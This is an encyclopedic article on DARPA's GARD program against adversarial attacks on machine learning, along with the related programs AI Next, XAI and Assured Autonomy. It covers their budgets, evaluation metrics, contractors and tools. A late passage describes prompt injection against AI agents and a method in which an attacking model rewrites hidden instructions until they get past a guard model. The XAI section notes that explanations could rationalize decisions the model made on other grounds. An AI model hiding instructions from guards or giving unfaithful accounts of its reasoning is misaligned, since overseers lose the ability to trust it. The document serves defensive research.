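# DARPA's GARD program, the AI Next campaign, and the related programs XAI, Assured Autonomy, RED and SABER

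## The AI Next campaign and GARD's place in it

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. From 2019 to 2024, the program funded work by companies and universities on defending machine learning against people who try to fool it. DARPA opened GARD five months after announcing AI Next, a campaign to invest more than $2 billion in artificial intelligence.

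Four other DARPA programs dealt with related problems. Two began before AI Next. Explainable AI (XAI) was about getting machine learning systems to explain their outputs, and Assured Autonomy was about safety guarantees for learning-enabled systems, which are vehicles and other machines controlled partly by a trained model. The two later programs were Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), on tracing attacks back to the tools behind them, and SABER, on attacking military AI to find its weaknesses. These four programs and GARD fit together well, and some of the same officials ran them, but that doesn't show that anyone planned them as a set. AI Next is the first place to look for such a plan because it took in AI research from across the agency.

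GARD addresses adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to a machine learning system's inputs or training data that make it err. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced the program, describes a stop sign with visual alterations that would not trouble a human driver. A self-driving car's machine learning system misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and on a real road the car would have driven straight through.

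Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, described how such attacks work in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). An attacker can add a pattern of noise to an image or other sensor data. An attacker who knows the algorithm can sometimes design a sticker for a physical object that makes the system overlook the object or mistake a tank for a school bus. Turek distinguished these attacks from ordinary hacking. AI systems have the usual flaws of software, but a sticker attack exploits what the model has learned, and the attacker doesn't have to break into the system.

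### How DARPA runs a program

The Defense Department set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, to keep the United States from being surprised again by an adversary's technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, the agency had $3.50 billion in fiscal year 2021. Most of its funding goes to outside organizations; Peter Highnam (2018), then deputy director, put industry's share at 67% and universities' at 17%.

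The central figure in this system is the program manager, an official on a limited term who designs or inherits a program and runs it with a good deal of freedom. GARD's first manager was Hava Siegelmann, of the Information Innovation Office. On February 6, 2019, DARPA held a "Proposers Day", a meeting where possible bidders hear about a program's technical goals. On February 12 it issued the solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, a public document that sets out the program's aims, scope, measures and schedule and invites proposals. DARPA expected to make several awards in one technical area and a single award in another, and it named Siegelmann as the technical contact.

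The winners become contractors, which DARPA calls "performers." In April 2020, fourteen months after the solicitation, Intel (2020) announced that it would serve as prime contractor and lead one GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology in a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

### Three waves and five areas

Steven Walker, DARPA's director, announced AI Next on September 7, 2018, at a symposium for the agency's sixtieth anniversary. He credited Highnam with leading it. DARPA (2018) justified the campaign with a history of AI in three waves. In the first, which began in the 1960s, engineers wrote down experts' knowledge as rules. Tax preparation software still works this way. In the second, which began in the 1990s, programs found statistical patterns in large amounts of data, which led to speech recognition and self-driving cars. These systems needed a lot of good data, adapted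 badly to new conditions, came with few guarantees and could not explain their results. DARPA hoped for a third wave of machines that would understand context and adapt to situations nobody had trained them for.

The third wave was an aspiration in 2018, and Turek still regarded it as one in 2023. He told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT belonged to the second wave and that he had seen no successful example of the third (*How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*).

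DARPA sorted the campaign's work into five areas, which it set out in DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*:

- New capabilities: using AI in the agency's other research, and to automate slow Defense Department procedures such as accrediting software before deployment.
- Robust AI: studying how AI systems fail, which DARPA thought poorly understood.
- Adversarial AI: dealing with inputs that dupe a model but would never fool a human, with corrupted training data (data poisoning) and with cyberattacks on the software itself.
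- High-performance AI: getting more computing from less electrical power, and cutting the need for labeled training data.
- Next-generation AI: building systems that can explain their actions and reason with common sense.

Only the last of these broad areas is plainly about third-wave AI. The work on robust and adversarial AI is meant to repair second-wave AI. Walker's plans for the campaign included both kinds of work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he gave the campaign three tasks: to center DARPA's AI work on contextual reasoning, to apply existing AI to security problems, and to analyze the inner workings of current AI, partly so that the military could have performance guarantees.

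The campaign also included a faster way to fund research, called AI Exploration (AIE), which DARPA had introduced in July 2018. Projects were to start within three months of DARPA announcing an opportunity, and researchers then had 18 months to establish whether an idea was feasible. Highnam described these projects as proof-of-concept studies that would measure an idea's risks and so speed up the start of full programs. DARPA renewed AIE in August 2019.

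### What the $2 billion covered

DARPA described AI Next as a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in "new and existing programs", so the total included research it was already funding. Walker gave a slightly lower figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which quoted him describing a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would comprise all of the agency's AI investments.

The reported number of AI programs also varies. On the day of the announcement, DARPA had more than 20 programs advancing the state of the art in AI and more than 60 applying it in some way, roughly the 80 (out of 250) that Walker mentioned. DARPA's *AI Next* later described a portfolio of "some 50" programs.

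Over Walker's five years, $2 billion comes to about $400 million a year, or some 12% of the $3.4 billion requested for DARPA in the 2019 budget. Divided among 50 programs, the $2 billion comes to $40 million each for the whole period, but this is an average across programs of very unequal size, not GARD's budget.

DARPA explains its yearly budget request to Congress in justification books. One of these, *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), lists $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal 2019 and a request of $17.2 million for 2020, when work was due to start on defenses and on a testbed (shared software for trying different defenses against the same attacks). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA requested $10 million for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was wrapping up. These figures don't give GARD's total budget, since they leave out 2021 through 2023 and three of the four are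 requests, which Congress can change. The $17.2 million request was equal to about 4% of the AI Next campaign's average annual spending.

The same books give some idea of how much of AI Next was new money. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019) lists funding for a project called "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis" at $69.2 million in fiscal 2018, $96.9 million in 2019 and a requested $161.2 million in 2020. With DARPA's projections for the following years, the project's total for 2019 through 2023 is about $777 million, well under half of the campaign's $2 billion. The rest must have come from other parts of the budget. GARD's money, for example, came from a separate account for basic research.

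DARPA's revisions to its own plans are a better gauge of new money. Between its last budget before the announcement and its March 2019 budget, the agency raised its fiscal 2020 figure for that basic research account by $18.3 million and for the applied research account containing the AI project by $65.6 million. It attributed the first increase to expanded AI initiatives, net of small cuts elsewhere, and the second to new AI programs. The two increases total about $84 million, far less than $400 million, though revisions to DARPA's other accounts may have been larger or smaller. Congress had separately added $40 million for AI to the two accounts in fiscal 2019.

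By April 2022 DARPA had invested about $2 billion through the campaign in four years, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022). That is an average of $500 million a year, somewhat faster than Walker's plan. The agency requested $412 million for AI in fiscal 2023 (the article also prints $414 million), most of it under AI Next. The campaign was probably more or less the sum of DARPA's AI research under one name, since amounts this large would be hard to explain as a new fund on top of that research.

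### Where GARD fits

GARD's membership in AI Next is an inference, drawn mainly from the campaign's "adversarial AI" area, whose description fits the program closely. DARPA did not list GARD among the campaign's programs, and it did not mention the campaign in the announcement that opened GARD, the program's budget entry, or the program's page, DARPA's *GARD*.

Highnam's briefing of October 3, 2018 makes the inference much stronger. He said that over the next twelve months DARPA would issue solicitations for new programs on common sense reasoning, theoretical foundations, adversarial AI and reducing the data that machine learning needs. GARD's solicitation came out four months later. The budget book of March 2019 has matching entries for the other three subjects. Machine Common Sense and Learning with Less Labels were first funded in fiscal 2019, as GARD was, and a line of work called Foundational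 Artificial Intelligence Science was to begin in 2020. Highnam had also placed "adversarial issues" under the theoretical foundations of machine learning, and GARD's first stated objective was a theory of defensible machine learning.

DARPA's leadership said publicly that it wanted a program on adversarial attacks and got one within months, which is some evidence of planning. But the idea may well have been in development inside the office before anyone fitted it to the campaign. In the budget entry, DARPA described GARD as expanding on technical challenges from an earlier program, Lifelong Learning Machines, which concerned systems that keep learning after their initial training. One sentence of the entry also calls the new program "RAIAD", which looks like a leftover working title.

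The order of events is clearer for XAI and Assured Autonomy. DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, under program manager Sandeep Neema, more than a year before Walker's speech. XAI also started in 2017. Both appear on Highnam's chart of the agency's AI investments, and DARPA used "explainability" as an example of the next-generation algorithms that AI Next would pioneer. AI Next took in both as "existing" programs, in the sense of the 2018 announcement, so it cannot have been the reason DARPA started them.

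### The end of the campaign

AI Next ended because its managers thought it had achieved its purpose. In April 2022, DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, called it successful and nearly finished. Almost half of DARPA's 250 programs were then developing AI or using it in new ways, up from about a third in 2018. C4ISRNET reported that she told an audience a "major top-down push" was no longer necessary. DARPA now lists the campaign as complete.

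AI Next's successor, AI Forward, began on a much smaller scale. Turek said DARPA had thought of it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The agency wanted AI it could trust, and the new systems were impressive but not reliable enough for decisions on which lives depend. He compared the state of the art to building a bridge, driving trucks over it to see whether it falls down, and then trying another design. In summer 2023 the agency held two workshops, one online and one in Boston, with about 200 people from companies, universities and government. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the Information Innovation Office, recalled in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023) that participants produced some 800 ideas and narrowed them to 35. One popular theme was how to detect, anticipate and blunt attacks that use AI.

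DARPA planned to turn the results into three AI Exploration projects, one more than it had first intended. It thus continued to use this quick funding route after the end of AI Next, the campaign that had made it prominent. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* presents AI Forward as building on AI Next, with trustworthiness as the new focus.

### Who ran the programs

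"Everyone is on a clock at DARPA," Turek told CSIS. Programs commonly run for about four years, and a manager's limited term may end before the program does or begin when it is half over. Turek arrived in 2018 and that summer took over a program on detecting manipulated images and video, which David Doermann had begun building in 2015. He also took over XAI for its last couple of years from David Gunning, who had created it during what Turek believed was Gunning's third tour at the agency. Turek then designed a follow-on to Doermann's program, started it in 2020, and handed it to Wil Corvey in 2022 when he was promoted into the office's leadership.

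Leadership of Assured Autonomy changed while its creator, Sandeep Neema, was still at DARPA. Neema was running the program in January 2020, when DARPA (2020) reported the end of its first phase. By May 2022, William Martin was project lead, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Neema left that September, according to DARPA's speaker biography, *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. Another of his programs, on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, went to Alvaro Velasquez, who discussed inheriting it in DARPA's *The model (and simulation) researcher* (2022).

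Velasquez may also have been GARD's last manager. Bruce Draper had succeeded Siegelmann by May 2022, when DOT&E's *GARD* (2022) listed him as project lead. Velasquez later explained the program's aims in ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024). That article is weak evidence, because it calls him only "a program manager at the agency" and dates GARD's announcement to January 2022, three years too late. The timing is possible, since Velasquez joined DARPA in August 2022, according to Defence IQ's *Integrating Unmanned & Autonomous Systems Across the Battlespace* (2024).

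| Program | Dates | Aim | Program managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 2017–2021 | Machine learning that can explain its outputs to users | David Gunning, then Matt Turek |
| Assured Autonomy | Announced August 2017; first phase over by January 2020 | Continual assurance that learning-enabled systems are safe and work correctly | Sandeep Neema, then William Martin (by May 2022) |
| GARD | 2019–2024 | Defenses against broad classes of adversarial attack | Hava Siegelmann, then Bruce Draper (by May 2022), then possibly Alvaro Velasquez |
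| RED | Under way by 2022 | Tracing an attack or falsified item to the tools and steps that produced it | Bruce Draper by 2022; first manager unconfirmed |
| SABER | After GARD | Red-teaming of military AI: authorized attacks to find its weaknesses | Nathaniel Bastian |

Draper is the firmest personal link among the five programs, because in 2022 he ran both GARD and RED. One person running two related programs can coordinate them without a plan from above, and Turek likewise described ideas at the agency as "very bottom-up-driven". This seems to conflict with Tompkins's "top-down push", but the two were probably talking about different things. Walker and Highnam could choose the subjects and find the money, as they visibly did with adversarial AI. It was Siegelmann's job to work out what a program on that subject should build.

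## What GARD set out to do and what it produced

When DARPA wrote GARD's solicitation in early 2019, researchers were growing pessimistic about defending AI systems. Attackers needed to know less and less about the systems they fooled, new attacks kept defeating new defenses, and some theorists had begun to argue that deep neural networks would always be vulnerable. DARPA saw promise in adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while it is learning and teach it to answer correctly anyway. The aim is for the model to withstand any attack within a chosen limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel. But the training was slow, and attacks outside the limit could still fool the model.

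GARD had three objectives: a theory of what makes machine learning defensible, defenses against whole classes of attack, and realistic tests to find out which defense works best in a given situation. DARPA would not fund work aimed solely at one attack.

The program covered both data poisoning and attacks on finished models. Some attackers would know everything about the model ("white box"), some could only send it inputs and watch the outputs ("black box"), and some could do neither ("blind"). Every defense team had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. DARPA considered physical attacks, such as stickers on street signs, especially important because they bypass defenses that protect only images already inside the computer.

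DARPA planned 48 months of work. In the first 12 months, teams would defend systems with a single sensor. In the next 18 months, they would defend systems with several cameras or microphones and face combinations of attacks. In the final 18 months, they would face white-box attackers, protect systems that combine different types of sensors, and build defenses that adapt.

### Separating the builders from the testers

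One group of contractors would develop theory and defenses, and another contractor would build the testbed. An organization could bid for both jobs but win only one, because DARPA wanted objective test results. A government evaluator, whom DARPA chose separately, would design the test scenarios and run the evaluations.

Research published a year later supports this rule, suggesting that the inventor of a defense is probably not the best person to break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defenses that had recently appeared at leading machine learning conferences. Their inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, but the tests were incomplete.

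### How DARPA planned to measure a defense

DARPA's two main measures use a model's accuracy under four conditions:

- N: no attack
- P: under attack, with no defense
- B: under attack, with a standard ("baseline") defense
- M: under attack, with the new defense

The defense figure of merit, (M − P)/(N − P), is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers, so a perfect defense scores 1. The improvement over the baseline, (M − P)/(B − P), is the accuracy the new defense recovers divided by the accuracy the standard defense recovers, so a score above 1 means the new defense outperforms the standard one.

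Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% normally, 10% under attack, 30% under attack with a standard defense and 60% under attack with a new one. The attack lowers accuracy by 80 points and the new defense restores 50, so its figure of merit is 50/80, or 0.625. The standard defense restores 20 points, so the new defense's improvement is 50/20, or 2.5. On images, the new defense would meet both of DARPA's targets for the first phase, only the improvement target for the second phase, and neither of the final targets.

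| Phase | Figure of merit (all data) | Improvement (images) | Improvement (audio and video) | M needed to meet both image targets in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.3 | above 1.3 | above 1.3 | above 36% |
| 2 | above 0.7 | above 2 | above 10 | above 66% |
| 3 | above 0.95 | above 3 | above 100 | above 86% |

The final target for audio and video is odd. In the example, a hundredfold improvement would take an accuracy above 2,010%.

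This happens because the improvement equals the figure of merit divided by b, where b is the share of the lost accuracy that the standard defense recovers, (B − P)/(N − P). If M is no higher than N, meaning that the defended model does no better under attack than the original does without an attack, the figure of merit can't exceed 1 and the improvement can't exceed 1/b. An improvement above 100 therefore requires the standard defense to recover less than 1% of the lost accuracy. In the example, it would have to raise accuracy from 10% to less than 10.8%.

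DARPA may have expected the standard defenses for audio and video to be about that useless. It noted that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio and no defenses against them. Even so, a team's chance of reaching the target would depend mostly on how bad the standard defense was.

Published tests from Armory, the testbed that contractors built for GARD, include less extreme cases of the same problem. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, an attack on simulated scenes cut a detector's score from 0.90 to 0.50, and a standard defense brought it back to 0.57. The score, mean average precision, rewards finding the right objects and penalizes false ones. Under attack, the detector reported about 23 nonexistent objects per image, compared with one normally. If the score is used in place of accuracy, even a perfect defense could not have achieved an improvement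 of more than about 5.7.

Sometimes the ratio doesn't work. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, one attack gave a speech recognizer a word error rate of 0.46, and the standard defense raised it to 0.53. B is then lower than P, so a new defense that worked would get a negative score. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, one attack using adversarial patches (printed or digital patterns that mislead a model) succeeded 99% of the time with or without the standard defense, so computing the ratio would mean dividing by zero.

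DARPA preferred the improvement ratio for comparing defenses across scenarios because a consistent baseline would account for how hard each scenario was to defend. These cases suggest that the ratio is badly suited to that comparison. The baseline wasn't consistent either. DARPA's example of a standard defense was a well-known form of adversarial training, but in at least one image test Armory used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to try to remove the attack with it. The same new defense gets a higher improvement score when the standard defense is weaker.

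It is also unclear how many inputs had to meet the targets. DARPA wanted scores for many random samples and set the target at the 90th percentile. Taken literally, this means only the best tenth of the samples had to reach it, though DARPA may have meant that nine tenths had to. DARPA also planned to consider the computing time, training and energy that each defense needed, since a defense could reach its target and still be impractical.

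### What GARD left out

DARPA barred contractors from inventing new attacks to advance their research. They had to use published ones, including any that appeared during the program, though the testbed contractor could adapt these to the scenarios. This kept the money on defense, but Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by tailoring attacks to each defense, and a library of published attacks can't include one designed for a defense that nobody has seen yet.

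GARD also excluded military systems and military data because it was basic research on machine learning in general. Bruce Draper, who became program manager shortly before the work began, mentioned a related program for the military in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, but did not name it. SABER later addressed AI on the battlefield, where DARPA (2025) still considered the security risks unknown.

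GARD excluded privacy because stealing or reconstructing training data doesn't cause the model to make mistakes. It also excluded general cybersecurity because it dealt only with weaknesses that come from the model itself.

DARPA excluded ordinary noise, such as static or a dirty lens, because a model that copes with it may still be easy to attack. Noise can confuse a model too, but an attacker can reliably produce an input that random noise would almost never create.

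A defense could include detecting attacks but had to do more, because a self-driving car that notices something wrong with a sign still has to work out what the sign says.

DARPA also excluded game theory and general AI strategy from GARD as more suitable for "other programs", and ordinary cybersecurity as better handled "elsewhere". It did not name a program in either case, not even Assured Autonomy, which was already under way. The exclusions seem intended more to keep GARD manageable than to divide related problems among a planned set of programs.

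### The contractors and their tools

Draper said in *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast episode from the Open Source Initiative, that GARD had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms, and companies did most of the work on testing. Intel and Georgia Tech led a team that worked on object detection in images and video. The team used "coherence" in space, time and meaning, on the idea that a real object should fit its surroundings and shouldn't turn into something else from one frame to the next.

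In December 2021, DARPA released a set of free tools from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research (DARPA, 2021). Armory, which Two Six maintained, lets a tester run interchangeable attacks and defenses under the same conditions. It takes many of its attacks from a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). IBM started ART in 2018, before GARD existed, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat. GARD extended the library. Draper described ART as the tool for people building AI systems and Armory as the tool for people testing them.

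The release also included APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. *APRICOT* (2019) explains that the patches were designed to make object detectors detect objects from ten classes that weren't there. The paper came out in December 2019, the month DARPA had told bidders to assume GARD would start, so work on the dataset probably began before the program did.

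Google contributed teaching material in the form of "test dummies". These are defenses that use common ideas but have faults Google's researchers already know about, so others can practice finding them. This addresses the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues had exposed.

Draper wanted the tools to be public because attackers could do great harm without attacking a military system, for instance by making self-driving cars crash across a city. He also cited cryptography, where methods have improved because anyone can try to break them.

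### The missing scores

DARPA does not appear to have published any scores for GARD's defenses against the solicitation's targets. What has come out is indirect.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes the object detection test in GARD's seventh evaluation. The images came from a driving simulator and contained green rectangles that an attacker could fill with any pattern. The patterns were added after the images were rendered, so the simulated weather and nearby objects didn't affect them. This test was entirely digital. DARPA had planned at least one physical test per phase, which other evaluations may have provided.

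*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), a defense from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland, gives some idea of what was achievable. It uses a network trained to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The software then finds every square of a plausible size that nearly matches the marked area and blacks them all out, which removes the whole patch even if the network missed part of it. The object detector receives only the masked image.

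The detector scored 49.0 on clean images. Under attack it scored 45.0 with the defense, 30.6 points more than without it, so the undefended score was 14.4. The defense therefore recovered 30.6 of the 34.6 points lost to the attack, a figure of merit of about 0.88, which is above GARD's second target and below its last. This is not an official GARD result, though Liu and colleagues used a model from Armory and photographs from APRICOT. On those photographs, the printed patches succeeded only 7.97% of the time without the defense and 2.17% with it.

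GARD's officials gave no figures. Matt Turek told CSIS in 2024 that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses". Draper was more cautious in the Open Source Initiative interview. He didn't expect anyone to find a defense that would stay perfect forever, and he said practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can calculate how much security a longer key provides, but nobody could yet do the equivalent for machine learning. By its own manager's account, then, GARD was still far from its first objective about a year before it ended.

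### Handover and end

By March 2024, DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon formed in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. Turek said the tools could then be customized for military needs. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA's budget documents scheduled both the handover and the end of the program for fiscal 2024. GARD started in December 2019 and its 48 months would have run out in late 2023, so it finished close to its original schedule.

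Some of the software is traceable after the handover. The CDAO's program for AI testing tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), includes HEART, a selection of tools from ART. IBM Research developed HEART, according to its *DoD Tutorial*. JATIC also helped pay for a successor to Armory, as the developers acknowledge in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*. These are testing tools, and their existence doesn't show that any GARD defense protects a military system in use.

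The CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but in 2025 the Pentagon moved it under the research and engineering office, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts feared that the move would sideline the CDAO's work, but a senior CDAO official said it had sped things up.

### The tools and defenses since GARD

Draper hoped an open-source community would maintain the tools, with IBM looking after ART and Two Six Armory. The results are mixed. Two Six archived the original Armory in 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms, its successor's latest packaged release dates from June 2024, and a separate count there shows only 61 downloads in a month. The successor also covers less than GARD did, since it deals mainly with attacks on finished models and leaves data poisoning for future versions.

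ART has far more users, with 27,716 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026, though that count includes automated ones. Its latest version was then a year old, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in ART up to and including that version. An attacker who plants a doctored model file where one of ART's components will load it can run code on the tester's machine. GARD left ordinary software flaws like this one to others.

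Defenses for image models remain imperfect. In *ARMOR++* (2026), about 20% of attacks got past an adversarially trained deepfake detector, even though the attackers hadn't adapted to the defense.

Newer work also deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that an AI agent will read. GARD concentrated on images, audio and video, and text was optional. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports a defense tested against attackers who could read an agent's conversation and adapt to it. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the defense reduced the attackers' success rate from 89% to under 4%, while the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 71%. A competing filter stopped almost as many attacks but lowered the task score to 55%.

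*WARD* (2026) applies the idea behind adversarial training to web agents. An attacking model rewrites its hidden instructions until they get past a guard model, and the developers then retrain the guard on the attacks that worked.

GARD's measures would be hard to apply to such systems. They depend on each answer being right or wrong, but people often have to judge whether a language model's output is harmful. Companies also change their hosted models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. DARPA is still looking for ideas on adversarial robustness, which is among the subjects of AI Forge, its 2026 program with the National Science Foundation, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*.

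## Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy

DARPA started XAI for people who rely on accurate models without knowing how the models reach their answers. It started Assured Autonomy for engineers who have to show that a vehicle is safe when part of its control system was trained. Stopping attackers was not the purpose of either program.

### Accurate models that give no reasons

The rule-based programs of AI's first wave could list the steps behind a conclusion. A trained model uses its own internal representations, which users can't follow, according to the program's 2016 solicitation, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

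DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items from a mass of video and other data, with many false alarms among the recommendations. The other was an operator who has to decide which missions an autonomous vehicle can handle. DARPA wanted both to have "appropriate" trust in the system, which includes doubting it when it is wrong, because simply trusting it more would not help them.

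DARPA also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which apply a series of simple tests, were often the least accurate and the easiest to explain. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrated this trade-off with a graph they called "notional", so it shows what DARPA expected rather than measured results. Aha led the program's evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory.

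Work on XAI began in May 2017 on a four-year schedule. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. Five of the eleven worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. For the first 18 months, each team chose its own test problems. DARPA planned to spend the remaining 30 months comparing the systems on common problems.

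### How the explanations worked

DARPA suggested three strategies. In one, "deep explanation", researchers alter or extend a neural network so that parts of it correspond to things people recognize. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons are active, the system can explain that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. It can also highlight the parts of the image that mattered most, retrieve similar cases from its training data and give reasons for rejecting other answers.

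The second strategy was to use "interpretable models", whose structure people can follow from the start. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas used a family of these models, which includes decision trees, to recognize activities in cooking videos.

The third, "model induction", means experimenting on a finished model to build a simpler one that behaves in roughly the same way. Charles River Analytics did something close to this, though its software also looked inside the network. The company demonstrated the method on a pedestrian detector and on the Atari game Amidar. It works as follows:

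1. A user names concepts that matter in the task. For a pedestrian detector, one might be "legs".
2. The software probes the network to find how it represents each concept internally.
3. The software runs experiments in which it includes a concept and then removes it, and records how the network's output changes.
4. From the results, it builds a causal model, which gives the probable effect of each concept on the output.
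5. When the network makes a decision, the software uses the causal model to infer which concepts were responsible and presents them to the user as a short narrative.

The third step gives this method an advantage over highlighting part of an image. If the output changes when the software removes "legs", the detector was relying on legs, or on something the software removed along with them. But the narrative comes from the causal model, so it will be wrong wherever that model differs from the network.

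Rutgers University's software explained models by example, picking the few items from a dataset that would best teach a person what the model had inferred.

### Testing the explanations on people

Gunning and Aha argued that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. The evaluators proposed five measures:

- whether the explanation met set criteria for a good one
- whether users found it satisfying
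- whether users understood the system well enough to predict its decisions
- whether users did their task better
- whether users knew when to trust the system and when not to

Each experiment was to compare up to four conditions. Users would work with the new system without its explanations, with all of them, or with only some of them. In the fourth condition, they would use a leading system that couldn't produce explanations. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. The fourth shows whether users would have been better off with a more accurate model and no explanations.

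The early results were encouraging, but Gunning and Aha gave no participant numbers or effect sizes. SRI International's team found that users performed substantially better when shown the visual evidence behind an answer. In Rutgers's experiments, explanations helped people reason more accurately about how a model handled unfamiliar images and judge how far to trust its predictions on familiar ones. The developers ran these studies themselves, and the first formal evaluations took place only in the fall of 2018.

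Later tests in real workplaces had worse results. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes two projects, one on matching papers to peer reviewers and one with fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial start-up. The analysts judged past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or genuine. They did no better when shown explanations from popular methods than when shown only the model's prediction. These were general-purpose methods, so the result doesn't show that the systems DARPA funded would also have failed.

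Explanations can also mislead users. Xuan (2024) found that users read more into explanations than they contained and were overconfident about what was missing. The explanations that were easiest to understand were also the easiest to misinterpret. This supports the evaluators' decision to measure satisfaction separately from understanding, because users can be satisfied with a clear explanation and still misunderstand it.

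A harder problem is whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons. DARPA's solicitation allowed methods that could offer a sensible reason for a decision the model had made on other grounds. DARPA suggested training a second network to write explanations without identifying the features the first network had used, and it welcomed story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

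None of the five measures tests faithfulness directly. Prediction comes closest, since a false account of the model should lead users to predict its behavior badly. But Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the traditional ways of scoring prediction tests can produce misleading results. In a study with 69 participants, they used a different measure to find out which people their explanations did and didn't serve well, and when. Three of the four researchers had earlier worked on a pilot study for Oregon State University's XAI team. Interpretability is still on DARPA's agenda as one of the subjects of AI Forge.

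### Why a trained component breaks the safety case

Engineers justify a safety-critical system with an assurance case, a chain of reasoning from test results and other evidence to the claim that the system is safe. Under the DO-178C standard for aircraft software, they have to show that the program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code the tests ran. They have to account for any code the tests didn't run, because it might do something the requirements don't specify.

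Cofer (2020), of Collins Aerospace, one of the program's contractors, explained in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* why this fails for a neural network. Nothing in a network's source code corresponds to a particular requirement, because the behavior comes from numbers set during training. Checking which code has run doesn't help either, because almost any image will run nearly all of it, and the network may still behave unexpectedly on the next image.

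Engineers can't make up for this with more road or flight tests. DARPA's August 2017 briefing for bidders cited a RAND Corporation estimate that proving a self-driving car safe by driving it could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Existing methods also assume that a system stops learning once it is in use, according to DARPA's program page.

DARPA proposed "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional safety case at design time and software would monitor and update it while the vehicle operated. Much of the evidence would hold only in certain circumstances, and the software would check whether those circumstances still applied. DARPA barred the contractors who supplied vehicles and test problems from also developing the assurance tools. It similarly separated builders from testers in GARD.

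The briefing included targets for a program of 48 months, the same length as XAI and GARD:

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify, in dimensions | 10 or more, with no trained components | 20, with 1–2 trained components | 40, with 2–4 | 100, with 4–6 |
| Extra computing needed for monitoring | None set | 50% | 30% | 10% |
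| Items of conditional evidence in the safety case | None set | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

The dimensions are the quantities that describe the system's state, such as position and speed. Meeting the figure in the last row would reduce physical trials to between 10 and 100. DARPA offered these figures as illustrations and asked bidders to propose measures suited to their own methods, so they are looser commitments than GARD's targets.

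### Finding the failures in Boeing's taxiing system

Boeing supplied one of the test problems, an experimental system called TaxiNet that steers an aircraft along the centerline of a runway. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes images, and a neural network uses each one to estimate how far the plane is from the centerline and how many degrees it is pointing off course. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer.

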